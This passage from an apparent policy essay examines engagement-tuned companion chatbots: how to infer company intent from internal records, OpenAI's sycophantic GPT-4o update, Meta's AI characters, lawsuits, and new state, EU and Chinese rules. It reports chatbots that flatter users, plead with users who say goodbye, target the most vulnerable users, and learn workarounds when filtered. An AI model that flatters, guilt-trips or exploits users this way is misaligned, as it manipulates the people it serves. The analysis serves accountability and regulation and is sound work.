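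The alternative is to hold companies responsible for what they could have foreseen. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, followed 18 American adults who used general chatbots for emotional support. Some said they became dependent, and some kept using the chatbots despite knowing the risks, often because they couldn't afford or find other help. The researchers argue that the tendencies behind this are foreseeable and strongest when people are emotionally vulnerable, so accountability should begin with a product's design and incentives instead of individual bad replies.

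OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update in April 2025 and acknowledged, in its account of what went wrong, that it hadn't treated the problem as a reason to block the launch. Vecchione and colleagues comment that recognising a risk is different from making it a priority.

In 2022 a company could perhaps have said that it had no reason to foresee that users would become dependent. Since then, researchers have shown how chatbots can learn through training to exploit vulnerable users, and Kirk and colleagues have found that warm chatbots make people sadder about stopping. A company that starts tuning for return visits today can hardly make the same claim.

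Lawyers may find the change smaller than it seems. Courts routinely infer intent or attribute it to people to allocate blame and manage risk. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that legal intent has never simply described someone's inner state.

But foreseeability alone is too broad a test. A publisher can foresee that a gripping novel will keep some readers up until dawn, and we don't usually think it has done wrong. A workable standard would also have to consider how bad the harm is, how many people it affects, and what the company could have done about it at a reasonable cost. The last factor resembles the doctrine of double effect's duty to look for less harmful alternatives. Such a standard would let us judge a company by whether it measured dependence and tried safer versions, without having to know what anyone was thinking.

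Intent still matters for blame. Most people would think worse of a manager who set out to make lonely teenagers unable to log off than of one who forgot to run a survey, even if the same number of teenagers suffered.

The distinction also helps predict what a company will do next. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) summarises the philosopher Michael Bratman's account, in which people look for ways to achieve what they intend and check whether they are succeeding. They needn't do either for a side effect. Suppose a regulator bans chatbots from pleading with users who say goodbye. A company whose chatbot did this by accident will remove the behaviour and won't look for a replacement. A company that wants dependent users will look for one, such as a character who falls ill when ignored, and will check that it works. A company that just wants more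 use will also look for a replacement, but it might settle for better conversations.

The right remedy therefore depends on what the company knew and wanted. If it didn't foresee dependence, telling it about the problem may be enough. If it never checked, a regulator could require it to measure how many users want to stop and can't. If it knows users become dependent and accepts that, only a penalty larger than the profit is likely to change its behavior. If it wants dependent users, requiring it to measure dependence could backfire, because it would learn which features make users dependent.

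## What internal product documents can and cannot show

A company's own records are the most direct evidence of whether it sought dependence, accepted it or never looked for it. Six kinds are especially useful:

| Document | What it bears on | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and metrics | What the company wanted more of | Almost every company wants more use |
| Reward weights (how much each signal counts in training) | Which behaviour the tuning encouraged | A number doesn't explain why someone chose it |
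| Experiment results | Whether tuning changed the chatbot, and whether that changed use | They cover only what the company measured |
| Staff warnings | What people knew, and when | The writer may have been wrong, or nobody in charge may have read it |
| Launch decisions | Which considerations won | The written reason may not be the real one |
| Rejected safeguards | How much the company would give up to protect users | The safeguard may simply not have worked |

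The dates of internal documents matter as much as their contents because they can show whether a company knew about a risk before it released a product. Suppose an experiment in March shows that a new version doubles the number of people still chatting at 3 a.m., a researcher warns about this in April, and the company releases the version in May. The company then knew about the risk before the release. If the experiment and the warning both date from June, it found out afterwards, and the question becomes what it did next.

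Records are much less likely to show that anyone's use became compulsive, unless the company asked people whether they wanted to stop.

### How documents reach the public

Lawsuits are one way to obtain internal documents. In a stage called discovery, each side must give the other its relevant records, some of which become public when a lawyer quotes them in a filing or a judge unseals them. Companies often resist handing over records. Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025) reports that New Mexico's attorney general won a fight in November 2025 to include Meta's chatbot records in a child safety case. Meta had called the request "entirely infeasible" so close to the trial.

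Regulators can also order companies to hand over records, employees can leak them, and companies sometimes publish accounts of their own mistakes. Some also publish research papers, which is how we know how much weight Meta gave to users' heart reactions.

Internal evidence is filtered differently depending on how it becomes public. Lawyers quote the lines that help their side, and employees who talk to reporters may have a grievance or have seen only part of what happened. A company explaining a mistake chooses which parts to explain. Regulators may see more than anyone else outside the company, but they often can't publish what they see.

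### What the FTC asked for

In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, ordered seven companies to answer questions about companion chatbots. *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children* (Lennett, 2025) lists them as Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and X.AI. Replika, Chai, PolyBuzz and Talkie aren't on the list.

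Anyone who wants to investigate a chatbot company could use the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* as a template. Its most relevant requests are these:

| Item | What the company must provide | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 7(d) | Any connection it has drawn between engagement and income | Shows what it stood to gain |
| 7(f) | Plans to "materially increase the frequency or duration of User chat sessions", including presentations to investors | Shows whether longer use was a goal |
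| 7(g) | Features designed to lengthen sessions, and features that did so anyway | Covers side effects as well as intended ones |
| 8 | Daily minutes for the median user and at the 75th and 95th percentiles | Shows whether a few heavy users account for a rise |
| 11(f), 12(d) and 14 | Safeguards it considered or tested, and why it rejected any | Shows what it put first |
| 17 | Documents about concerns that staff raised | Shows what people knew |
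| 19 | Research on harm or on the amount of use, including A/B tests | Covers the link from behaviour to use |

The definitions broaden these requests by counting "extended or excessive use" as a harm and time limits as a safeguard. A company that tried a midnight cut-off and dropped it should therefore have to explain why. The definition of research includes outside studies the company has read, so its answer would also show which published warnings its staff had seen.

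The order also has gaps. The FTC asked how companies trained their models, but not specifically which user reactions they rewarded or how heavily. A company could answer in general terms and leave out the most important number, the weight it gave each reaction. For many items, it need only produce documents "sufficient to show" its answer, so it can choose which ones to hand over. The FTC did ask for all documents about staff concerns.

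The public has learned little so far from the FTC's study. In June 2026 the agency's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told MLex (2026) that the companies were cooperating and data was arriving. He expected to publish a report in 2027, although such studies usually take about five years. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* covers a separate investigation, which the agency confirmed in September 2026.

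Even the FTC's finished report may not reveal much about any one company, because the agency will publish confidential information only in aggregate or anonymously. We might learn, for example, that three of the seven companies tested session limits and dropped them, but not which three.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is the best-documented case of feedback tuning going wrong in a product that people used for companionship. OpenAI published its own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a week after the launch. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), published in the New York Times, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

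OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, including some to memory, weakened the main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

Giving the thumbs signal more weight can change which reply scores higher. Suppose an honest reply scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the thumbs signal makes up a tenth of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.7 to 6.3. If it makes up four tenths, the flattering reply does, 7.2 to 6.8.

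OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It wrote that each change had looked beneficial individually, so it had presumably tested the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal separately from the rest. The results would be some of the best evidence on whether user feedback makes a chatbot sycophantic, but OpenAI left them out of its explanation.

Before OpenAI launched the new version, the usual automated tests looked good and people in the A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's launch process had no test for sycophancy, and it didn't include the work its researchers were doing on emotional reliance. The company followed the automated and A/B test results over the expert testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

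The update reached all users by Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the chatbot's written instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### What the reporters add

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff called the new version HH. Four employees told them that people in the A/B test preferred its replies and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI doesn't mention return visits in its account, but does say that it looks at "usage patterns" in its A/B tests.

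The two accounts are harder to reconcile on the warnings. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing hadn't explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the reporters that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both could be true if the team discussed it among themselves but didn't include it in the formal test results. The dated Slack messages would show who knew what before Friday.

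It helps to keep what OpenAI has admitted apart from what others have reported:

| Claim | Source |
|---|---|
| The update rewarded thumbs-up ratings | OpenAI's own account |
| People in the A/B test seemed to like it | OpenAI's own account |
| They were also more likely to return daily | Four employees |
| Some testers felt that something was off | OpenAI's own account |
| Staff set up a channel about sycophancy | Three employees |
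| OpenAI pays attention to whether users return | A company spokesperson, on the record |
| OpenAI set a goal of 5% more daily users in October 2025 | Four employees |

If the employees are right about return visits, the update is evidence for the first two links, because tuning made the chatbot more flattering and that version brought more people back. But the update also changed ChatGPT's memory and gave it fresher data, either of which could have made people return. The case also provides little evidence about compulsive use. The reporters found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, some after chatting for many hours a day, but a delusion is a different harm from being unable to stop chatting.

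The rollback is some evidence that OpenAI wouldn't accept just any behaviour to get users to return. But it came only after widespread public ridicule, and the same reporters say Altman described the restored version, from late March, as too sycophantic as well. OpenAI kept that version because it had improved at maths, science and coding.

### Break reminders and usage targets

OpenAI's trial with MIT found that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst outcomes. Safety researchers at the company then suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team. Three employees said some colleagues thought the trial was too small and not rigorous enough. The idea lapsed for months, until reports emerged of how badly some users had been affected.

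The sceptics' objection was reasonable, since the study hadn't randomised how much people chatted. But a reminder to take a break is easy to add and remove, so there is little need to prove harm first. OpenAI could have shown it to a random half of people in long sessions and asked both halves a week later whether they were happy with how much they had used ChatGPT.

*Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*, a Wall Street Journal article (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), describes the tuning in more detail. Millions of times a day, ChatGPT showed users two answers and asked which they preferred. OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a distillation of these choices and called the method "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. Low (2025) reproduces the article's text in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*.

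People who worked on the model said that early versions tuned heavily on user feedback were barely better on internal tests of subjects like science and reasoning. They did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers. Daily use also rose, which one person called a "'wow' bump". Some staff had warned that relying too much on user feedback could make the model unsafe.

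If the Journal's sources are right, user feedback had been central to GPT-4o's success for about a year, and engineers kept relying on it because it worked. Someone who read only OpenAI's own account might think user feedback had been a late addition that became hard to control.

OpenAI kept pursuing growth after the rollback. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and his message linked to a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked in a memo for "better use of user signals", according to the article that Low reproduces. OpenAI told the newspaper that it balances user feedback with expert review, and that it had changed its training to keep this feedback from having too much influence.

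By then OpenAI had published its estimate of heightened attachment among users, so it could no longer say that it hadn't studied the problem. It had also added break reminders and made its default model less flattering. These steps fit a company that knows some users become attached, tries to limit the harm and still wants people to use its product more. To find out how it weighs these aims, we would need to know whether it has ever kept a safeguard that clearly reduced use.

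### How much should a document change our minds?

One way to weigh a document is to ask how likely it would be to exist if the company sought dependence, and how likely if it didn't. The first probability divided by the second is the likelihood ratio, and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose we start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a company sought dependence, which is odds of 1 to 9. With invented probabilities, three documents would change this as follows:

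| Document | Probability if sought | Probability if not | Ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A memo urging more daily use | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 12% |
| A safeguard dropped, with no reason given | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 | 15% |
| A safeguard dropped because it cut usage | 0.4 | 0.05 | 8 | 47% |

The memo is very weak evidence that a company sought dependence, because nearly every company would write one. Most companies that sought dependence wouldn't write the last document, but they would be eight times as likely to write it as other companies, so finding it multiplies the odds that a company sought dependence by eight.

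OpenAI's goal of 5% more daily users is like the memo. The lapsed break reminders belong nearer the middle row than the last, because the reported objection was to the quality of the study. A message rejecting the reminders because they shortened sessions would make the same decision much stronger evidence.

Documents of the same kind also shouldn't each count in full, because a company that writes one memo urging more daily use will probably write dozens. Ten such memos would multiply the odds by about 5.6 if they were independent, nearly as much as the evidence that a safeguard was dropped to protect usage, but the nine after the first add little.

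The column for companies that didn't seek dependence also combines companies that would act very differently. Suppose a tenth of them knew about dependence and accepted it, and would drop a safeguard to protect usage with a probability of 0.3. The rest would do so with a probability of about 0.02, which keeps the average at 0.05. After we see the document, the chance that the company sought dependence is still 47%, but there is another 32% chance that it knew about dependence and accepted it. So the document is good evidence that the company knew and went ahead, but much weaker evidence of whether it sought dependence or only accepted it.

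### Meta's AI characters

The New Mexico case has produced the most detailed public record of a company's internal disputes about companion chatbots. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes emails and messages that the state obtained through discovery and made public in January 2026.

In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults create romantic characters under 18 was neither advisable nor defensible. Meta's global head of safety agreed that staff should push to block this. In March an employee wrote that colleagues had "pushed hard for parental controls" that could turn the chatbots off, but that leaders of the AI team had refused, citing a decision by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions could become teenagers'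 main use of the companions.

A company's refusal to add a safeguard can be strong evidence, but the reason recorded here has nothing to do with usage. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, Zuckerberg wanted to frame the issue around choice and "non-censorship". The filings concern sexual content and minors, and in the messages Reuters quotes, nobody discusses whether people could stop using the characters. Sexual role-play may bring some people back, and parental controls would have let families limit use, but these documents still aren't evidence that Meta wanted compulsive users.

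Other chatbot evidence from the case also focuses on content. NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that an expert witness for the state cited internal tests in which Meta's chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time. A chatbot could follow every content rule, such as a ban on sexual messages to children, and still keep a child up until four in the morning.

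### Records from social media and tobacco

The Instagram documents from the same case are much more relevant to compulsive use. New Mexico's First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) describes a May 2020 Meta presentation with a diagram in which fewer notifications lead to fewer sessions, which lead to less time spent. An expert witness testified that people inside Meta considered autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications to be "dark patterns and addictive-like designs".

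An August 2022 presentation, "Late Night Use", reported that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviours associated with problematic use, and that 7.4% were active at times when most people would probably be losing sleep. These figures seem to come from patterns of behaviour, which don't establish that the teenagers wanted to stop. No company has published anything comparable about a companion chatbot.

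The presentation shows that a company can look for signs of problematic use in data it already has, but we can't apply its Instagram percentages to chatbots, which are a different product. Meta could run the same analysis on its AI characters, and the FTC has ordered companies to provide data on time-of-day patterns among minors. If Meta has done this analysis for its characters, the results would be more informative than further memos about growth.

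The tobacco archives show what a much fuller record can reveal. Legal settlements in 1998 forced the major American cigarette companies to open millions of internal documents to the public, and the University of California, San Francisco now keeps them in a searchable library. In a 1963 memo, Addison Yeaman, general counsel of Brown & Williamson, wrote that the company was selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they didn't believe nicotine was addictive.

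Those documents were so damaging because what people wrote privately contrasted with what their companies said publicly. The chatbot record so far contains no contrast as stark. OpenAI helped run a study of emotional dependence and published the results, and has also published its own estimate of how many users seem attached. It may have played down the problem, but that is very different from those companies' three decades of denial.

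In the case of tobacco, independent researchers had established that smoking kills and that nicotine is addictive, so the documents mainly had to show what the companies knew. With companion chatbots, nobody has yet shown that tuning on feedback makes use compulsive. If an executive wrote that "we are in the business of selling dependence", that would be good evidence of what the company wanted, but the executive might be wrong about whether it worked.

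Cigarette companies could adjust how much nicotine reached the smoker, and the archives contain much about how they did it. The closest equivalent in a chatbot is probably the weight on a signal such as return visits, a number that someone sets and can change. Nicotine's effects were well understood, but the effect of that weight depends on what the chatbot happens to learn.

### Selective quotation and hindsight

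Meta accused New Mexico of "cherry-picking documents" and said that even the state's selection showed Zuckerberg wanting to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users. One February 2024 message supports this, but in it an employee is relaying his view, and the filing contains no messages that he wrote himself. Both Meta's defence and the state's accusation so rest on second-hand accounts of what he decided.

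Selective quotation can make weak evidence look strong even when every quotation is accurate. Suppose that one message in 100,000 at an ordinary company jokes about getting users hooked, compared with one in 10,000 at a company that wants them hooked. If we picked a message at random, finding such a joke would be ten times as likely at the second company as at the first. But lawyers who search a million messages will almost certainly find at least one at either company, so a single example is almost no help in distinguishing them. The total would be strong evidence, because we would expect about 10 such jokes at the ordinary company and about 100 at the other.

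Hindsight also makes warnings hard to interpret. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the New York Times that some harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". She and her colleagues had argued about companionship and emotional manipulation as early as 2020, when Replika was using OpenAI's technology. Others replied that adults should be free to do as they liked, and the two companies eventually stopped working together. Some employees therefore did foresee a risk of this kind, but the argument concerned another company's app, and we don't know whether the people who approved the 2025 update had heard of it.

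The testers' unease before that update raises the same difficulty. OpenAI ignored a clear warning if its Model Behavior team rarely objected to new versions, but going ahead was more understandable if the team felt that something was off about four versions in five and most of those turned out fine. OpenAI could check its records of earlier launches to find out, but outsiders can't if they see only the one warning that came true.

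Even a plain number can mislead without context. Daily active users are the people who open ChatGPT on a given day, however long they stay. OpenAI could meet a goal of 5% more daily users by attracting new customers, or by persuading people who use it on Mondays to use it on Tuesdays too. A goal of 5% more minutes from people who already chat for four hours a day would be far more worrying, but newspapers might report both as "usage targets".

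### When companies stop writing things down

The "Late Night Use" presentation exists because someone at Meta decided to study the subject. A company that studies dependence creates evidence that could be used against it in court, and it can avoid this by not doing the research. Lawyers may therefore advise against the research that users most need.

Tobacco companies faced the same incentive. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a scientist at Philip Morris, found that rats would press a lever to get nicotine. The company blocked him from publishing the work and closed his laboratory in 1984. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the industry had suppressed research and destroyed documents.

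There are only hints of the problem at Meta. Briefly's *Meta balked at turning over AI chatbot records in lawsuit* reports that Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, claimed that Meta's legal team interfered with internal research on youth safety. Meta argued that his testimony was irrelevant to the New Mexico case. Nothing public shows that any chatbot company has stopped studying dependence for fear of lawsuits, though such a decision would be hard to find in company files.

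This affects how much we can conclude from a clean record. The company in the earlier example had a 10% chance of having sought dependence. If it kept full records and a thorough search finds no document showing that it dropped a safeguard to protect usage, that chance falls to 6.6%. But if its staff have learned to be careful, the probability of finding such a document when the company did seek dependence might be only 0.1 instead of 0.4. The same empty search would then lower the chance only to 9.5%.

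Training settings and A/B test results are much harder to keep off the record than a manager's request, which can be made by phone. To train a chatbot, engineers have to specify which signals to reward and how heavily, and to choose between versions in an A/B test, they have to store the results. Nobody writes these files to impress a reader. An investigator should request them early, before they are routinely deleted, along with the results for every version the company tested but decided not to release.

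## Whether the law asks about intent

A company that keeps its motives off the record can still break most of the rules that apply to companion chatbots, because few of them require proof that it wanted users to become dependent. But many do require proof that a user came to harm, which can be just as difficult. These examples show the range:

| Rule | What the company must have had in mind | Must a user have come to harm? |
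|---|---|---|
| China's draft rule on design goals (2025) | The goal of making users dependent | No |
| Punitive damages in California | Malice, oppression or fraud, which can include knowingly disregarding people's safety | Yes |
| Negligence | Nothing in particular, but it must have been careless | Yes |
| Defective design | Nothing, though the risk usually has to be foreseeable | Yes |
| The EU AI Act's ban on manipulation | Either the aim or the effect of distorting behaviour will do | Harm must at least be reasonably likely |
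| New York's 2026 law on chatbots and minors | Nothing about dependence | No |

### Suing over a harmful product

Someone who sues an American chatbot company for harm usually relies on product liability, a body of mostly state law about unsafe products. She might argue that the chatbot's design was defective, which in many states means showing that a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. She might also argue that the company was negligent, meaning that it took less care than a reasonable company would have, or that it failed to warn her of a danger it knew or should have known about. None of these claims requires her to show that anyone wanted to hurt her. A company can lose even if it never checked its users for dependence, because a failure-to-warn claim can rest on a danger the company should have known about.

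Companies that run A/B tests may already have built a reasonable alternative design. Meta, for example, had a version of its assistant that gave no weight to users' heart reactions, and it scored better for helpfulness than the versions tuned on them. A company in that position couldn't easily claim that leaving out the feedback would have ruined the product.

Causation is harder to prove. Suppose a man loses his job after months of chatting until four in the morning. If he sues, he has to persuade a jury that the design made the chatbot harder to leave, and that he would probably have kept his job otherwise. The company will point out that he was already sleeping badly and might have spent the same nights on video games. The jury only has to decide what is more likely than not for this one man, so he could win before researchers have settled whether tuning makes use compulsive in general,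 or lose even if it does.

Regulators can use consumer protection law instead. The FTC can treat a practice as unfair, regardless of the company's intent, if it is likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they can't reasonably avoid and that the benefits don't outweigh. A company would probably argue that users can avoid the injury by closing the app, so evidence that some of them had tried to stop and failed would be central.

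### The social media verdicts

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable to a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. The award was $6 million (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*). According to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), the jury found that the companies had harmed her health by designing their services to be addictive.

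Her claim was for negligence, so the jurors didn't have to find intent, only that the companies had been careless and that this was a substantial factor in harming her. Half of the $6 million was compensation for that harm. The other half was punitive damages, for which California requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud. Malice includes despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety. The jury therefore did consider the companies' state of mind, but a company that knew about the danger and went ahead could meet this standard without wanting anyone to become addicted.

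The judge let the verdict stand in June. Both companies appealed in July, as ABC News reported in *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict* (2026) and *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026).

Also in March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law, which allows such penalties only for wilful violations. That case was mainly about child safety and what Meta had told the public, so it is less relevant to compulsive use.

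A jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and chatbots differ from social media in at least one relevant way. Somebody at a social media company built the endless scroll, but a chatbot may have learned during training to plead with users. This may matter little in a negligence case, because the company still chose what to reward and decided to release the chatbot.

### Settlements and pending chatbot cases

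Google and Character.AI settled the best-known companion chatbot case before it reached a jury (Browning, 2026, *Stealing Hearts, and Data*). The plaintiff was a Florida mother whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide after talking to a Character.AI chatbot. Families in New York, Texas and Colorado had brought similar suits against the same companies.

In May 2025 the judge in the Florida case allowed product liability claims about the app's design to go ahead, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. A judge deciding whether a case can proceed assumes that the plaintiff's account is true, so the ruling didn't establish what the chatbot had done to the boy.

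Because the parties settled, no court decided whether Character.AI's tuning had changed its chatbots, whether that had changed how much the boy used them, whether he had lost control of his use, or what the company had intended. A company can have good reasons to settle a case that it expects to win. If it has a 20% chance of losing $30 million and a trial would cost $4 million in legal fees, fighting the case would cost it $10 million on average. Settling for $8 million would save it an average of $2 million. A settlement also ends discovery, so documents that might have resolved these questions may never become public.

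The pending cases make different claims. JCOTS describes a suit that Kentucky brought against Character.AI's owner in January 2026, alleging that it uses "deceptive, addictive design loops to hook minors". Of the three suits discussed here, this one is the most relevant to compulsive use. Pennsylvania sued the same company over a chatbot that presented itself as a psychiatrist, and Florida sued OpenAI for allegedly leading people to think ChatGPT had clinical expertise. Pennsylvania and Florida could win their cases without showing that any user became dependent.

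Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that eight more states sued OpenAI in October 2026 under their consumer protection laws, accusing it of hurting children and deceiving adults. Browning reports that OpenAI and Microsoft also face a suit in California over ChatGPT's alleged role in a Connecticut man's killing of his mother and himself.

### What the state laws forbid

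New York and California passed the first state laws on companion chatbots in 2025. New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 and requires companies to have safety protocols for users in crisis, according to Flack Broadcasting's *Governor Hochul Announces Safeguards for AI Companions Operating in New York State*.

An earlier version of California's chatbot bill would have required companies to take reasonable steps to stop chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates", according to an analysis for the California Assembly. The law that passed, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), includes neither rule. It requires crisis protocols, disclosure that the chatbot is AI, and a reminder to take a break every three hours if the company knows the user is a minor.

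Other states then went further. By the end of July 2026, JCOTS had counted 16 new chatbot laws that year. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) notes that those two states' laws restrict manipulative engagement techniques, unlike California's 2025 law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart Chatbot Laws* (2026) rates Washington's law as the most prescriptive of the three. All three laws let individuals sue companies directly.

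Washington's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version that passed the state's House, Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), combines several standards. It applies when a company knows that a user is a minor or directs its chatbot at minors. The company must then take "reasonable measures" against techniques that "cause the AI companion chatbot to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship". "Reasonable measures" is a test of carelessness, and "cause" is a test of effect. Some of the listed techniques are also defined by their purpose, such as excessive praise "designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use".

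If a chatbot learned in training to praise its users, the company could argue that nobody designed the praise for any purpose. But on Klenk's account of unplanned purposes, the purpose of the praise is to prolong use if the company kept it for that reason. A court might not need to settle this, because the listed techniques are only examples and the praise could break the general rule even if it isn't one of them.

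New York's governor signed a stricter law on 28 October 2026, and it also takes effect on 1 January. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) lists twelve types of unsafe feature that companies may not offer to minors, including flattery, emotional appeals, and outputs implying that the chatbot has a personal relationship with the user. The state doesn't have to show that the company intended any of this or that anyone was hurt.

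The law mentions knowledge only in relation to the user's age. Before offering these features, a company must use an approved method to check that the user isn't a minor, so it can't protect itself by not asking. No law described here requires companies to ask adults whether they have become dependent.

One item on New York's list comes close to regulating tuning. It forbids outputs that "optimize user engagement that supersede the covered AI companion's safety guardrails". A company would probably break this rule if it overrode its safety filter to show a reply that its reward model predicted would prolong the conversation. But if the company has no guardrail against dependence, a reply can foster dependence without superseding a guardrail.

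Only the state's attorney general can enforce New York's law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. A court can also order a company to destroy data it obtained unlawfully and any algorithm it trained on that data. For a company that tunes its chatbot on users' conversations, losing the tuned model could cost far more than the fine.

California passed a second law in September 2026, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide. Its main duties start on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), chatbots will by default cut children off after an hour of continuous use or two hours in a day, and won't send them push notifications. Only a parent can change these settings. The limits apply regardless of why a child keeps chatting, so no one has to prove that a reward model caused late-night use.

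Companies must also assess the risks to children before they release a new or substantially modified chatbot, including severe and foreseeable psychological harm to "a reasonable child". This standard could leave out some of the children most at risk. In experiments by Williams and colleagues, one chatbot targeted only the most vulnerable 2% of its users. A company with such a chatbot might argue that it wouldn't harm a reasonable child, although a court could answer that a reasonable child can be lonely.

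Here is how the three laws would probably apply to two of the goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues tested, if a chatbot said them to a child:

| Law | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | "I want to say one more thing" |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Forbidden as an emotional appeal | Unclear; the engagement rule might apply |
| Washington | Forbidden as simulated distress when a user wants to leave | Forbidden if the company designed it to discourage breaks, or if it prolongs an emotional relationship |
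| California (Adam's Law) | Forbidden as discouraging a break | Forbidden if it counts as discouraging a break |

The three states' laws apply most clearly to the plea. It is unclear whether any of them applies to the "one more thing" message, which is more effective.

### Europe and China

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Despite the word "purposefully", the company needn't have intended the harm, according to the Act's preamble. The European Commission's guidelines also accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training without anyone planning it.

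Compulsive use may still fall outside the ban, because the manipulation must also impair someone's ability to make an informed decision. Users who understand the risks but can't cut down are well informed and struggle to act on what they know.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks that their design creates, including risks to users' mental wellbeing. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok had broken the Act with addictive features such as endless scrolling and autoplay. The Commission didn't need to show that TikTok intended to addict users. However, the Act covers services such as social networks, marketplaces and search engines, so a standalone companion app may not be subject to these duties.

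In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules that prohibited companies offering human-like AI services from making it a goal to replace users' social lives, control users psychologically or get them addicted. The draft also required companies to assess how dependent their users were and to intervene when someone seemed addicted, so a company couldn't avoid responsibility by failing to check for dependence. Without these requirements, a company could have complied by setting a goal of more return visits and never mentioning dependence.

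### Should the effect be enough?

The main argument for judging companies by effects is that optimisation can do harm without anyone intending it. A law that required proof of intent would miss such harm and would give companies another reason not to study dependence. A regulator can also test an app for a behaviour listed in the law, by sending it 200 goodbye messages, without a legal dispute over internal documents.

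Good products have some of the same effects as harmful ones, so a rule against those effects could also block improvements. Read literally, California's abandoned rule against encouraging "increased engagement" might have barred Meta from fixing characters that answered Hindi speakers in English, because the fix gave those users a better reason to keep chatting.

Rules about particular behaviours can also be too broad. New York forbids chatbots to use health information that a minor shared in an earlier session, so a girl who tells a chatbot she is dyslexic must repeat this in her next session to get help that takes it into account. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that the Business Council of New York State argued the bill would effectively ban minors from increasingly essential tools. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, raised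 a similar objection in 2025 when he vetoed a bill on companion chatbots. California Legislature's *Governor's Veto AB 1064* (2025) describes that bill, which would have kept children from any companion chatbot "foreseeably capable" of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm.

The same dispute has arisen over social media. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed a California law against "addictive features" for users under 16. The group argued that the law defined these features so broadly that it would amount to a full ban.

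Vague wording makes all this worse, because a cautious company may remove features the law was not meant to cover. Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) recommends testable requirements based on concrete product features. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told Levy that New York's law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins".

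But the more exactly a law describes what it forbids, the easier it is to get around. When Williams and colleagues filtered out lies about completed bookings, their chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Similarly, if a company removes the replies a law forbids but goes on rewarding long conversations, its chatbot may well learn other ways to prolong them. None of the three state laws limits which user reactions a company may reward.

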